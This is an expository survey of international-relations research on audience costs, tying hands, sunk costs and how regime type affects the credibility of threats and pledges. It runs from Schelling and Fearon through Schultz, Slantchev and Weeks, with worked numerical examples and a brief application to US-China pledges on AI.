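# Audience costs and regime type in the credibility of international commitments

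## How a state makes a promise believable

A credible commitment is a pledge that others believe because they expect whoever made it to have good reason to keep it when the time comes. Governments pledge to defend allies, respect borders or stop testing weapons, and since the 1950s economists and political scientists have tried to explain why some of these pledges convince foreign governments and many do not. One explanation is that a leader who breaks a public threat or promise to another state may lose votes, supporters or office at home. Political scientists call this penalty an audience cost, and they reason that a leader who faces a heavy one will try to avoid it by keeping his word. Since 1994 they have debated whether the penalty depends on regime type, meaning how a state chooses and removes its leader.

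### Cheap talk

Inside a country, courts make many promises believable. Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, pointed out that textbooks count the "right to be sued" among the privileges of a corporation. A firm that no one could sue would have trouble borrowing money or signing a contract, since its partners would have no recourse if it broke its word. Governments mostly lack this privilege in their dealings with each other. Reiter (2025), in the *Introduction* to his book on tied hands, recounts that the United Nations never acquired the power to make states honour their treaties, and that the veto of the five permanent members often deadlocked the Security Council. Scholars call this condition anarchy, and Powell (2006) describes it as one in which states are unable to commit themselves.

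The lack of a court to enforce promises between states would matter less if governments could trust each other's stated intentions. But suppose one government plans to leave its neighbour alone and another plans to invade next spring. Both benefit if the neighbour keeps its army in barracks, so both will say they want peace, and the neighbour learns nothing. Threats have the same problem, since a government that would fight and one that would back down both want the opponent to expect a fight. Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if making it carries no penalty for the speaker, whether or not it is true. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure rivals about its use of AI, uses private diplomatic assurances as its standard example of cheap talk. Patell and Guest do not dismiss such assurances altogether, because officials who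 stress the same aims over years of contact give a rival some noisy evidence of what their government wants.

Schelling remarked in *The Art of Commitment* that nobody doubts American troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt they would defend France. That doubt was reasonable during the Cold War, because carrying out a nuclear threat on behalf of an ally would invite a nuclear reply. Soviet leaders could question whether an American president would choose to do so, and repeating the threat more forcefully would not have settled the question.

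### Tying hands

Schelling argued that a negotiator can sometimes gain by giving up his own freedom of choice. In his example, a man wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. If he says that $16,000 is his limit, the seller has no reason to believe him. But suppose he first makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he would rather walk away. His statement about his limit is now true, and he only has to show the seller the contract to prove it.

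This is called tying hands, which means making a pledge believable by raising the penalty for breaking it later. The bet works only if the buyer cannot get out of it and the seller can see that he cannot. Schelling noticed that the seller might offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, which would put the buyer and seller back where they started. A penalty therefore binds best when the people who could cancel it are hard to reach or have no wish to bargain.

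Voters and union members fit that description fairly well. Schelling described union officials who stir up their members before a wage negotiation until the members would throw out any negotiator who came back with less than $2 an hour. Management then faces negotiators who could not accept $1.60 even if they wanted to. Diplomats do something similar when they make public statements to turn opinion at home against any concession. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he had the idea in graduate school and then saw it used during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations in Europe and Washington.

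James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) presents a formal theory of how leaders convey what they want. In this theory, a leader ties his hands by creating audience costs, which he will suffer only if he fails to follow through. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) identifies President Clinton's preparation to intervene in Haiti as one of Fearon's examples. Clinton publicly mobilized a large force, which he then could not easily bring home without having achieved something.

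A public commitment does not always keep a leader's hands tied, because the other side may want to help him back down. Schelling advised negotiators to give an opponent an argument that would make a concession look consistent with his earlier statements. Quek tested this kind of move in a later paper, *Untying Hands*. In his experiments, a counterthreat, a reassurance or an appeal to norms from the rival state could each reduce the public cost of backing down. So the foreign government that a leader is trying to convince can partly control the size of the audience cost.

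### Sunk costs

Fearon also described a different remedy. A government can pay a cost at once, whatever happens afterwards, to show how much it cares. The idea came from economics, where Michael Spence had described sellers who take a costly step before the buyer responds, with the cost differing between good and bad products. For example, a car dealer might have every car stripped and checked before putting it on sale. The work costs him far more if the cars are poor, and he has spent the money whether or not anyone buys.

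For diplomacy, Fearon and most writers after him use the example of mobilizing troops. Suppose a disputed province is worth 10 to one government and 2 to another, and that calling up the army costs 3. The government that values the province at 2 would not pay 3 for it even if the bluff were certain to work, but the other government would. A rival who sees the mobilization can therefore infer that it is dealing with the government that values the province at 10.

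In practice, a signal rarely just sinks costs or just ties hands. Fearon found few pure examples of a sunk cost, and Slantchev, in his work on military coercion, argues that military moves do both, because an army that has already mobilized is also more likely to win and so has less reason to back down. Quek classifies costs by when a government pays them and whether the payment depends on what it does later. The cost of building an American nuclear base abroad is sunk, but the base also costs money every year it stands. Quek calls this yearly expense an installment cost and puts it at roughly $260 million for one NATO base, compared with a total of $384 million for building the special facilities at existing airfields. He also identifies costs that a government pays in advance and recovers if it keeps its word. When he tested all four types in experiments, high costs always made a signal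 more believable, but low costs did so only when the sender could recover them.

Fearon concluded that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this raises the risk of war by locking them in. Reiter disputes that they behave this way. He argues that war by mistake is so damaging that governments keep a way out and prefer to sink costs, which leaves them free to change course. He cites the alliance treaties signed since 1945, all of which contain language loose enough to let a signatory stay out of a war. But his claim is about commitments to fight, and he says expressly that governments may weigh flexibility differently in other areas. A promise to hold back does not drag a state into the wrong war, though it is dangerous if the rival cheats. Reiter's evidence does not settle whether leaders would refuse to bind themselves to such a promise.

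### Revealing a preference and changing one

The two remedies affect a foreign government's beliefs in different ways. A signal can reveal what a leader already wants, or it can change what he will want to do later. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that scholars had often conflated the two before Fearon's paper.

A small model in Tomz's *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (2009) shows how the reaction at home can make a threat believable. Leader A demands something from Leader B and threatens war. B may give in or resist. If B resists, A must either fight, for a payoff called *war*, or back down, for a payoff *d* that represents the reaction at home. B should believe the threat only if *d* is lower than *war*, since only then will A prefer to fight. Suppose war is worth −2 to A. If nobody at home minds a retreat, *d* is 0, A will retreat, and B can safely resist.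 If the public would punish a retreat so severely that *d* falls to −3, A will fight, even though war is still worth −2 to him, and B will give in if the prize is not worth a war to him.

Now suppose A spends 1 on military exercises before the crisis, with no public watching. This lowers his payoff from fighting to −3 and from retreating to −1, so he still prefers to retreat. The spending can help him only by persuading B that he is not the sort of leader who values war at −2. Schelling had a stronger effect in mind, a change in the leader's own later choice, when he wrote that the United States gives up options "not just to display our intentions but to adopt those intentions".

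The difference between proving intent and facing a penalty for breaking a promise matters most when a foreign government worries about the future. Proof of what a leader wants today is of limited use if he may change his mind or leave office within five years. A penalty that lasts that long is worth more, provided it also applies to his successor.

### Threats and pledges of restraint

Most of this theory developed around threats. A threat commits a state to do something harmful if its opponent crosses a line, and if the threat works, the state never has to carry it out. A pledge of restraint is a promise not to do something, such as deploy a missile, attack a satellite or build a certain weapon. The state must keep it every day it is in force, whatever the temptation to break it. Schelling wrote that an agreement needs promises whenever it leaves either party an incentive to cheat, and he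 illustrated this with a simple game in which both players prefer mutual restraint to mutual cheating, but each does best by cheating while the other holds back. If neither can bind himself, both cheat, and both know in advance that they will.

Threats and promises of restraint also differ in what outsiders can see. If an opponent crosses the line, the world knows within days whether the threatening state sent its troops. Schelling still recommended attaching threats to visible acts, such as carrying a weapon, rather than to intentions, such as planning to use it. By contrast, outsiders cannot easily tell a state that keeps a promise of restraint from one that breaks it in secret. Schelling gave everyday examples of the same problem: an employee who agrees not to steal from the stockroom, a teacher who agrees to keep politics out of class, and a voter who sells his vote but casts it by secret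 ballot. Inspection is especially hard with AI. Patell and Guest argue that a rival would have to check the advanced systems it knew about and also establish that no others existed, perhaps by tracking large amounts of computing power across the whole country.

Schelling wrote that a party can stake its reputation on a pledge only if both the pledge and the outcome become known, which rules out pledges whose outcome is by nature unobservable. Audience costs have the same limit, because a public cannot punish a breach it never hears about. Even strict voters bind a leader to a pledge of restraint only to the extent that a breach is likely to become known.

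Another difficulty is that sunk costs may not distinguish a peaceful government from an aggressive one. A government that calls up its army over a province shows that it cares about the province, because an indifferent one would save its money. But the government that would pay most to look peaceful may be the one that is planning an attack and needs its victim to relax. Patell and Guest make this argument for the extreme case of a state that expects AI to give it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its preferred outcome on all rivals and keep that position. Such a state would gain so much from being left alone until it had that advantage that it would match any sum a peaceful state spent on reassurance. The argument is weaker where an attack would still be risky for the attacker, as it has been for most of the history of arms control.

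Schelling suggested ways around the problem. The parties can base their bargain on something they can observe, as an employer does when treating a certain loss of stock as proof of theft. They can remove the temptation to cheat. For example, two countries that agree not to use an island for military purposes may have to make the island useless. The parties can also divide a large promise into small ones. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other does, the one who pays second may cheat. If they pay in many small turns, neither risks more than one instalment, and each has a reason to keep going. This last method needs no audience, but each side must be able to see what the other has paid.

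### Regime type

When the public punishes a leader for breaking a pledge, the pledge's credibility may depend on what kind of public the leader has. The simplest version of this argument compares democracies, whose citizens can vote their leader out, with autocracies, whose subjects have to rely on a coup or a revolt, which is harder and more dangerous. On this reasoning, a democratic leader has more to lose by going back on his word, so foreign governments should believe him more readily. Schelling remarked in 1956 that democratic and totalitarian governments might differ in their ability to get themselves tied by public opinion, but he didn't say which had the greater ability. Fearon developed this remark into a theory with his 1994 model.

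An older view holds the opposite. According to Reiter, George Kennan and others thought after 1945 that democracy made American commitments less believable. They blamed voters for the timid foreign policy of the 1930s and expected them to balk again at supporting a war on an ally's behalf. Voters can punish a leader for keeping a burdensome promise as well as for breaking one.

Politicians disagree about which leaders risk more by backing down. In 2006 Tomz and three of his students asked British members of parliament whether a democratic leader or a dictator would be more likely to lose power at home after backing down from a military threat. Forty-six percent chose the democratic leader, 32 percent chose the dictator, and 22 percent saw no difference. The team interviewed only 75 members, so the gap between the two leaders could be due to chance. Those who worried about the dictator said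 that he has nobody to share the blame with, that he depends on looking strong, and that his successors may kill him if he falls, whereas a defeated prime minister can retire. Later research on autocrats who answer to other elites took up the possibility that dictators can also lose power by backing down.

The penalty must also be visible abroad to reassure other governments. A dictator is bound by a pledge if his colleagues would remove him for breaking it, but a foreign government that doesn't know this will trust him no more than before. The question is therefore whether other governments are more likely to believe a government that its own people can punish, and whether that holds for promises of restraint as well as for threats. This question applies to the pledges on AI that the United States and China now exchange.

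## 1994 to 2006: why democracies were thought to signal better

Before 1994 most scholars expected a threat to work if the state making it had the stronger army or cared more about the issue. Fearon set out to revise this view in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*. In its companion article, *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon (1994) modeled a crisis and gave the main role to domestic politics. He argued that once a confrontation is public, the outcome depends on which leader would lose more by backing down.

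### Escalating until neither side will retreat

In Fearon's game, two states want the same prize, such as a piece of territory. At every moment, each leader can attack, back down or escalate, for example by moving more troops to the border. The crisis ends when one leader attacks, which starts a war, or backs down. A leader who backs down loses the prize to the other and suffers an audience cost at home. Each leader knows his own cost of war but can only estimate his opponent's.

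The audience cost starts at zero and grows as long as the confrontation lasts. *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining* (Özyurt 2014) restates the game in a form that is easy to quantify. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to each side, and a war would leave each 20 worse off than if there had been no dispute. Leader A's audience cost grows by 4 a week and Leader B's by 1 a week. After five weeks A would lose as much by backing down as by fighting, and from then on he prefers to fight. B does not reach that point until week 20. If both leaders knew all this, B would give up on the first day, because he could see that A would hold out until week five and then attack, so waiting could gain him nothing.

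Neither leader knows how bad a war would be for the other, so each has some reason to wait and see. Each week of waiting adds 4 to A's loss if he later backs down, so at the start it makes sense for him to wait only if B has at least a 4 percent chance of giving up that week and leaving him the prize of 100. Waiting a week adds only 1 to B's potential loss, so a 1 percent chance that A will give up is enough for him. A would always wait if B's chance of giving up were above 4 percent and would back down at once if it were below. In equilibrium, both leaders are just willing to wait, with B giving up at a rate of about 4 percent a week early in the crisis and A at about 1 percent. A, the leader with the more demanding audience, therefore backs down less often.

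Escalation also conveys information. A leader who could not bear a war will probably drop out early, so the longer a leader stays in, the more likely it is that he would fight. But if both leaders stay in until backing down is worse than war for each of them, neither will retreat, and they will fight even though both would have preferred a settlement at the outset. Slantchev (2006), in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, remarks that this solution to leaders' inability to show their resolve can be worse than the problem.

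Fearon's main result was that the side with the stronger domestic audience is "always less likely to back down". Observable differences in military strength and interests have no direct effect once the crisis has begun. They can still matter earlier, because a leader in an obviously weak position can stay out of the crisis.

### What Fearon assumed about democracies

In Fearon's model, leaders' audience costs grow at different rates, but nothing identifies Leader A as the leader of a democracy. Fearon added the link to regime type as a "plausible working hypothesis", based on the contrast between democracies, where citizens can vote a leader out, and other regimes, where they have to overthrow him. If that contrast holds, audience costs rise faster in democracies, and democratic governments can signal their intentions more clearly. Two democracies might then also suffer less from the security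 dilemma, in which each state's defensive preparations alarm the other.

Fearon assumed that an audience punishes a leader who escalates and then backs down, and that the punishment grows with the escalation. His historical examples of audiences included kings, rival ministers and politburos as well as voters. His argument therefore allowed for autocrats whose colleagues punish them for backing down, a possibility that Jessica Weeks developed in 2008.

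Even with these assumptions, whether "always" holds depends on how the model treats resolve. A leader in Fearon's game refuses to back down only because he would rather fight than suffer the audience cost. Özyurt supposed instead that some leaders would never back down, whatever the prize or the cost of war, perhaps because they are sure that politicians at home would reject a retreat. In that version, most flexible leaders in B's position drop out quickly, so one who is still there after several weeks looks like one of the stubborn ones and gains a reputation for resolve faster than A does.

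That reputation outweighs A's advantage if many leaders are stubborn to begin with and the prize is small compared with the cost of war. In Özyurt's simplest case, where two states differ only in their audience costs, this happens when the odds of facing a stubborn leader exceed the prize divided by the cost of war. If the prize is worth 20 and war costs 40, that ratio is one half. If 40 percent of leaders are stubborn, the odds are two to three, which is more than one half, so the leader whose audience cost rises faster does worse. A democratic leader may therefore have good reason to avoid a public stand over something minor. Özyurt points out that leaders do choose when to take such a stand, citing President George H. W. Bush, who explicitly threatened Saddam Hussein over Kuwait in 1990 but, like Clinton, stayed vague about Bosnia.

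### A threat in numbers

A single round of threat and reply, as in Tomz's model, is much simpler than Fearon's game, but with probabilities added it shows how far the rival should believe the threat. Suppose a leader demands a province worth 100. He has a 0.5 chance of winning a war and would lose 70 by fighting either way, so fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 70 = −20. If he can retreat without penalty, he will do so as soon as the rival resists. With an audience cost of 30, retreating is worth −30, and he would rather fight.

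The rival does not know whether the leader he faces is resolute, meaning willing to fight if the rival resists. Suppose 30 of every 100 leaders in this position are resolute, and all 30 make the threat. Of the other 70, 20 percent bluff, which adds 14 threats. The rival would hear 44 threats, 30 of them genuine, so a threat should raise his belief that the leader is resolute from 30 percent to about 68 percent (30/44). If all 70 bluffed, he would learn nothing from a threat. If fear of punishment cut bluffing from 20 percent to 5 percent, a threat would raise his belief to about 90 percent.

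Whether 68 percent is enough to make the rival back down depends on what he has at stake. Suppose war is worth −50 to him and he keeps the province, worth 100, if the threat turns out to be a bluff. At his original belief of 30 percent, resisting is worth 0.3 × (−50) + 0.7 × 100 = 55, so he resists. At 68 percent, resisting is worth about −2, so he gives up the province.

Schultz (1999), in *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?*, solved a general version of this one-round game. He found that as the challenger's audience costs rise, the target becomes less likely to resist, but the risk of war first rises and then falls. When audience costs are low, an increase turns some bluffs into genuine threats while many targets still resist, so wars become more frequent. When audience costs are very high, every threat is genuine and targets know it, so there is no war. Schultz suggested that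 this pattern might explain why studies disagreed about whether democracies fight fewer wars overall.

### Why voters would punish a bluff

In the example, the leader fights because retreating would carry an audience cost of 30, but it is not obvious why voters would impose that cost. Schultz asked why citizens would punish a leader for getting caught bluffing when bluffing is sometimes the best strategy. They might even be relieved that he had kept them out of a war. Tomz found that scholars disagreed about how the public would react. Some expected it to punish a retreat, others expected indifference, and Stephen Walt thought that voters might reward a leader for having tried.

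Fearon argues that citizens punish a leader who abandons a public commitment because he has damaged their country's honour. He adds that citizens benefit from being known to punish such leaders, because this makes their leader's threats more credible, and that they would write the penalty into his employment contract if they could. Slantchev objects that wanting to be bound to punish a leader does not bind citizens to do it. Once the crisis is over, citizens who wanted the same things as their leader have no reason to dismiss him for doing what they would have done themselves. They would have a reason if they cared more about the dispute than he did, but Slantchev thinks this is rare, since public opinion in a crisis more often opposes the use of force. He cites the months before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when domestic opposition in the United States may have led Saddam Hussein to doubt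 the American threat.

Alastair Smith's *International Crises and Domestic Politics* (1998) gives voters a more selfish reason than honour to punish a leader, which is to get rid of him if he is incompetent. The model assumes that a leader knows his own competence better than voters do, and that competent leaders get better results from intervening abroad. If a leader threatens to intervene and then does nothing, voters infer that he expected to do badly, conclude that he is incompetent, and replace him. Incompetent leaders foresee this and make no threats, so foreign governments can believe the threats they do hear.

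Slantchev and Schultz both found gaps in Smith's account. No leader in the model ever makes a threat and then backs down, so Smith had to assume what voters would think of one who did. He assumed they would think the worst, and the deterrent depends entirely on that assumption. The absence of punished leaders does not refute him, because a penalty that deters perfectly would never be observed. Schultz's objection is harder to answer. A leader who never made a threat has also declined to intervene, so it is unclear why voters should think him any more competent than one who threatened and backed down.

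### What an opposition party reveals

Schultz had meanwhile proposed a different explanation, in which democracies can signal well even if voters never punish a broken threat. Foreigners hear only from the government in an autocracy, but in a democracy they also hear from an opposition party that competes openly for votes. If the government threatens a war that few voters support, the opposition can gain by saying so, and the foreign rival learns that the threat is weak. If the war would be popular, the opposition tends to support the government, which confirms that the threat is serious. Democratic governments therefore choose their threats more carefully, and their threats are more effective. Eric Siegel made a related argument about the press, which can inform foreigners about a country's military strength and political divisions whether or not the government wants them to know.

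In Fearon's account, the domestic audience gives a leader a reason to keep his commitment by penalizing him if he breaks it. In Schultz's, the opposition only reveals what the leader was already likely to do, which on its own is a weaker guarantee of his later conduct. But an opposition party may form the next government, so its support is also some evidence that a commitment would outlast the leader who made it. Fearon's penalty doesn't provide this evidence because it applies only to that leader.

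Both accounts contradict an older argument that goes back to Kant. In a republic, the people who bear the burdens of war have some say in starting it, so leaders risk losing office if those burdens are heavy. Schultz calls this the institutional constraints view. Like Kennan's doubts about American voters, it implies that a democracy's threats are less believable. The rival theories make overlapping or ambiguous predictions about the number of crises and wars, but clearly different predictions about how targets respond. Targets should resist democratic threats more often if democracy mainly constrains leaders, and less often if it mainly provides information.

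### The first statistical tests

Audience costs are hard to test directly. If the penalty for backing down is severe, leaders foresee it and avoid situations where they would incur it, so counting how many lost office after backing down would mislead. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, describe how this reasoning led researchers to call audience costs the "dark matter" of political science. The early studies looked for traces of the penalty in how disputes unfolded.

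Most empirical studies in this period relied on lists of militarized interstate disputes (MIDs), in which at least one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. The version that Schultz used contains 2,042 disputes between 1816 and 1992 and identifies which side took the first military action. A dispute was reciprocated if the target responded with its own threat, display or use of force, which happened in about half of all cases. Researchers treated a missing response as a sign that the target believed the threat and did not want to escalate.

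This is an indirect measure. A target can refuse a demand without taking military action, and Schultz acknowledged that targets that took none may still have done something else. In about 27 percent of his cases, the initiator was not demanding any change. Dropping those cases did not alter his results, but doubts remained about what the data meant, and Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser later based a critique on them.

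Joe Eyerman and Robert Hart's *An Empirical Test of the Audience Cost Proposition* (1996) found that crises between two democracies passed through fewer stages of escalation than crises between other pairs of states, as one would expect if democracies understand each other's signals sooner. Eyerman and Hart recognized that the reason could also be that democracies regard threats against each other as illegitimate. Because the finding concerns pairs of democracies, it doesn't show whether an autocracy would believe a democracy's threat, which is the question that matters between the United States and China.

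In *Audience costs and interstate crises*, Partell and Palmer (1999) also used militarized disputes, but they tested a prediction closer to Fearon's main result, that domestic audiences influence which state gets its way. Özyurt counts this article and a 2001 study by Christopher Gelpi and Michael Griesdorf as empirical evidence that audience costs exist. But success in a dispute is ambiguous evidence, because a state can win for many reasons, including choosing its opponent well.

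Schultz designed his test to separate the informational theories from the constraints view. He had usable data on 1,654 disputes from 1816 to 1980, which he divided into pairs of initiators and targets. He counted a state as democratic if it scored above 6 on a scale from −10 to 10, as about a quarter of the initiators did. He then estimated how the initiator's regime affected how likely the target was to reciprocate, controlling for military power, shared borders, alliances and the type of demand.

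Targets reciprocated less often against democracies. When a minor power demanded a policy change from a neighbouring autocratic minor power, the estimated chance of reciprocation was 43 percent if the initiator was an autocracy and 34 percent if it was a democracy. When a major power confronted a minor one, the chance fell from 34 to 25 percent. The relative reduction was between a fifth and a quarter, about the same as when an autocratic initiator was a major power instead of a minor one. Whether the target was a democracy made no measurable difference, so Schultz's result, unlike Eyerman and Hart's, also applies to autocratic targets.

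Schultz's result was statistically significant only when he left out the 250 disputes during the two world wars. Leaving them out roughly doubled the estimated effect. He treated them separately because targets reciprocated in only 41 percent of cases during the world wars, compared with 62 percent at other times. He also found the effect when he analyzed 1816 to 1913 and 1946 to 1980 separately. But he could not explain why it faded during the world wars, even after allowing for states that were already fighting someone else.

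Democratic leaders might also choose targets that are likely to give way. To check this, Schultz compared disputes involving the same target, so that a country's general tendency to back down could not distort the result. The estimated effect shrank by about 30 percent, a change he judged could be due to chance. The comparison could not detect whether a democracy had waited for the right moment or chosen an issue on which a particular rival was likely to yield, and Schultz accepted that careful selection of targets might still explain his result.

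Even a perfect version of the test could not have shown why targets believed democracies, because explanations based on audience costs, a vocal opposition and a free press all predict less reciprocation. Schultz's evidence counts against the idea that democracy mainly weakens a government's threats, but it fits his own theory as well as Fearon's. Which theory is right matters for applying the result to other kinds of commitment. If threats worked because the opposition party had endorsed them, voters may never have been prepared to punish a government for failing to carry one out.

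### Citizens have to hear of the failure

Voters cannot punish a foreign policy failure they never hear of, so whether they punish one depends on who informs them. The people who know most about a policy are usually competing for their votes. Slantchev built a model of what citizens could learn under different regimes. He defined an audience cost as the fall in a leader's chance of keeping office when citizens infer something unfavourable about the leader. He derived this penalty from the model, whereas Fearon had assumed it.

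In the model, a leader's policy may be good or bad. He and the opposition know which, but the citizens do not. The leader can drop the policy or continue it. If he continues it, the opposition can endorse or criticize it, and he can silence critics by repression, which is easy in an autocracy and difficult in a democracy. The citizens then decide whether to keep him. They can vote him out if he has not used repression, but if he has, they can remove him only by revolting.

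When an autocrat can repress easily, the opposition endorses every policy, so citizens learn nothing from its praise. In a democracy the opposition can speak freely, but it wants office and would like voters to think every policy is bad. Voters know this and discount its criticism. The opposition tells the truth only in regimes between these two, where repression is costly enough that the leader would use it to defend a good policy but not a bad one. The opposition then risks criticism only when the policy is bad. The conditions for this are narrow. In Slantchev's numerical example, the cost of repression has to lie between about 0.66 and 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1.

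When politicians are the only source of information, neither a full democracy nor a full autocracy produces audience costs in this model. This is a problem for both Fearon's account and Schultz's, since Schultz relies on what the opposition says. Slantchev notes that Schultz assumed voters assign credit and blame by a simple rule, which gives the opposition party a reason to be careful. Without such a rule, the party has no reason to be honest.

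A free press can partly restore the democratic advantage. In Slantchev's model, the media do not seek office, and they report whether a policy is succeeding, with some errors and perhaps some bias. A leader's chance of re-election equals the probability that voters assign to his policy being good. A simplified calculation shows why the media's independence matters. Suppose that half of all policies are good, that leaders continue all of them, and that voters rely on the press alone. If the press reports correctly 90 percent of the time, a leader with a good policy has an 82 percent chance of re-election and a leader with a bad one has an 18 percent chance. Now suppose that the government pressures the press, which then reports success for 95 percent of good policies and 45 percent of bad ones. A leader with a good policy now has a 65 percent chance and a leader with a bad one has a 35 percent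 chance. The gap between them has shrunk from 64 points to 30, although the elections are just as free as before.

Slantchev concluded that audience costs need not rise steadily as a country becomes more democratic, and that they vary among democracies depending on how well each protects the media from political manipulation. His model leaves out the foreign government and treats all citizens as alike, so it does not estimate how large these differences are.

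Baum and Potter (2013), in *Looking for Audience Costs in all the Wrong Places*, later looked for such differences among actual democracies. They argued that electoral rules affect how many major parties a country has, and that more parties mean more opposition to the executive and more politicians willing to expose its failures. What these politicians reveal reaches voters only if voters have good access to the mass media. In Baum and Potter's statistical tests, leaders of countries with more parties and good media access had more success with their threats, and targets were less likely to reciprocate the conflicts those leaders initiated.

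Baum and Potter give opposition parties a larger role than Slantchev did. His model has a single rival who gains from any damage to the leader, but several parties that compete with each other as well as with the government may be easier to believe. If Baum and Potter are right, a foreign government judging whether a democracy's voters will hold their leader to his word should ask how many parties could expose a failure and how many citizens would hear them. The United States has a large and free press but only two major parties, so on this account it may signal less well than a democracy with many parties and an equally free press.

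## 2008 to 2014: autocrats who answer to other elites

The early statistical tests treated autocracies as a single group. Schultz, for example, found that targets resisted threats from democracies less often than threats from autocracies, which ranged from hereditary monarchies to communist states. In *Autocratic Audience Costs*, Weeks (2008) argued that this comparison was misleading. Most dictators stay in office only as long as other powerful people in the regime support them, and Weeks thought these insiders could punish a leader in much the same way as voters. Rulers who crushed their rivals, like Saddam Hussein and Kim Jong Il, fit the popular image of a dictator, but she considered them a minority.

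### Three conditions for an audience cost

Weeks set out three conditions for audience costs to make a leader's threats believable. Some group at home must have the means and the motive to act together against him. That group must think that backing down after a threat is worse than never making one. Foreign governments must also be able to see that the group might punish him, which Weeks called the visibility condition.

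None of this requires elections or a free press. Voters may need the press to learn of a failure, as in Slantchev's model. But the members of a politburo already know what their leader threatened and whether he followed through, so censorship does not protect him from them.

Moving against a leader is dangerous for anyone who does it alone, and this protects him. Weeks compared the insiders' situation to the stag hunt, a standard coordination game. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they both go after it, while either can catch a rabbit by himself. Each would rather share a stag, but a hunter who goes after one alone catches nothing, so he will try only if he expects the other to join him.

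Suppose two ministers both want a new leader. If both move against him, each gains 10. A minister who moves alone is punished and loses 10, and one who keeps quiet neither gains nor loses. A minister should then act if he thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to join. If the leader can have plotters shot, so that a minister who moves alone loses 90, the minister needs to be at least 90 percent sure that the other will join.

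Players in an ordinary stag hunt could solve the problem by talking, because neither has a reason to lie, but ministers under surveillance do have one. Each may praise the leader in public whatever he thinks in private, which the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification. As a result, neither learns that the other would join him. Democracies avoid this problem by protecting speech and assembly, so citizens can say openly that they want the leader gone. Most citizens of an autocracy lack this protection, but Weeks observed that insiders sometimes have it.

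### Control of the police and of appointments

Weeks argues that insiders' ability to act together depends on who controls the security services and appointments. Stalin controlled the secret police and could dismiss, arrest or kill officials at will. Saddam Hussein and Augusto Pinochet also used their intelligence services to find dissenters. After Stalin died in 1953, the Communist Party sharply limited the secret police's power to try and sentence people. Civilian bodies took over these functions, and neither Nikita Khrushchev nor his successor Leonid Brezhnev had exclusive control of them.

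This change made it possible to remove Khrushchev in 1964. The plotters waited until they were certain of support from the KGB, majorities in the Central Committee and the Presidium (as the Politburo was then called), and party officials across the country. Khrushchev had no police force of his own, and the KGB was independent enough that he did not learn of the plot in time to punish anyone.

Appointments affect what an insider can hope to gain from a successful plot. If a minister owes his post to the leader and would lose it under a successor, the gain of 10 in the example becomes a loss, and he will not act even if he is sure that his colleagues will. Saddam Hussein and Kim Il Sung gave high offices to relatives, and Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia chose ministers from humble backgrounds who would have nothing without him. Pinochet moved officials between posts before they could build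 a following.

In the Soviet Union after Stalin, by contrast, party officials elected the Central Committee, which chose the Politburo. Nearly all top officials kept their jobs when Khrushchev fell. Officers in the Argentine junta of 1976 to 1983 likewise owed their rank more to the military hierarchy than to the president, and they ousted three presidents in seven years. The junta could treat the population as it liked, but no president could fill the junta with his own followers.

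A leader could also try to buy his colleagues' loyalty. Weeks gave two reasons for leaving this out of her main argument. Insiders who are free to organize can limit the leader's control of public money, as the ruling party did in Julius Nyerere's Tanzania, where rules also capped officials' pay. And if a leader's retreat angers his colleagues and he has to spend more on them as a result, the extra spending is a cost of retreating.

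### Whether elites object and foreigners notice

For the second condition, Weeks drew on others' arguments that voters would punish a leader caught bluffing because replacing the leader can restore the country's credibility and because a failed bluff suggests incompetence. She saw no theoretical reason why generals or party officials should care less about credibility or competence than voters do.

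She offered no direct evidence that they care as much. The experiment she cited, by Tomz, measured how members of the public judge a leader who backs down, and she wrote in her conclusion that the interests of elite audiences were "poorly understood". Slantchev's objection to Fearon also applies here, since colleagues who agreed with the retreat have little reason to dismiss the leader for it. But some of them may want his job, and a humiliation abroad gives them a chance to take it. In that case the punishment depends on rivalries within the regime as well as on the broken threat.

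Weeks supported the third condition with newspaper reports. In September 1961 the London *Times* asked whether a military clique was putting pressure on Khrushchev. In November 1962 it reported that he was facing criticism at home for his recent agreement to withdraw Soviet missiles from Cuba, and in the spring of 1963 it followed the rise and fall of his support. Foreign readers could also follow the changes of president in Argentina. Anyone interested in North Korea would have learned that Kim Il Sung had once purged 17 of the 26 members of his Politburo, and could infer that the rest were unlikely to challenge him.

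A new government may have a parliament or a governing council on paper, but neither foreigners nor its own members can be sure the leader will obey the rules until someone has tested them. Weeks therefore expected new regimes of every kind, including new democracies, to have trouble making their threats believable.

### Sorting the autocracies

To test her argument, Weeks needed to know which autocrats answered to other people. She used a classification by the political scientist Barbara Geddes, who had asked three sets of yes-or-no questions about each autocracy and assigned it to the type that got the most yeses. Several questions were about the security services and appointments.

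In a party-based regime, which Geddes called a single-party regime, the party influences policy, controls most access to power and government jobs, and has working local organizations. In a military regime, a serving or retired officer governs with the support of the armed forces, and senior officers have a routine way to influence policy and appointments. In a personalist regime, the leader personally controls the security apparatus, and high office depends on his favour. Weeks also counted as personalist any regime that Geddes had described as a mix of personalist rule and another type.

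Geddes had not classified monarchies, so Weeks used a distinction drawn by Michael Herb. In a dynastic monarchy, the ruling family holds the senior offices and can replace the monarch, and its members keep their influence if he falls. In a nondynastic monarchy, such as Iran under the Shah, the king excludes his relatives from important posts and appoints loyal followers.

Weeks classified any country whose institutions had changed substantially within the previous three years as either a new democracy or what she called a nondemocratic interregnum. She did this even if Geddes had already classified the regime, because foreigners at the time could not have known that it would last. This left a mixed group of settled autocracies that Geddes had left out, including South Africa under apartheid, Iran after 1979 and several former Soviet republics.

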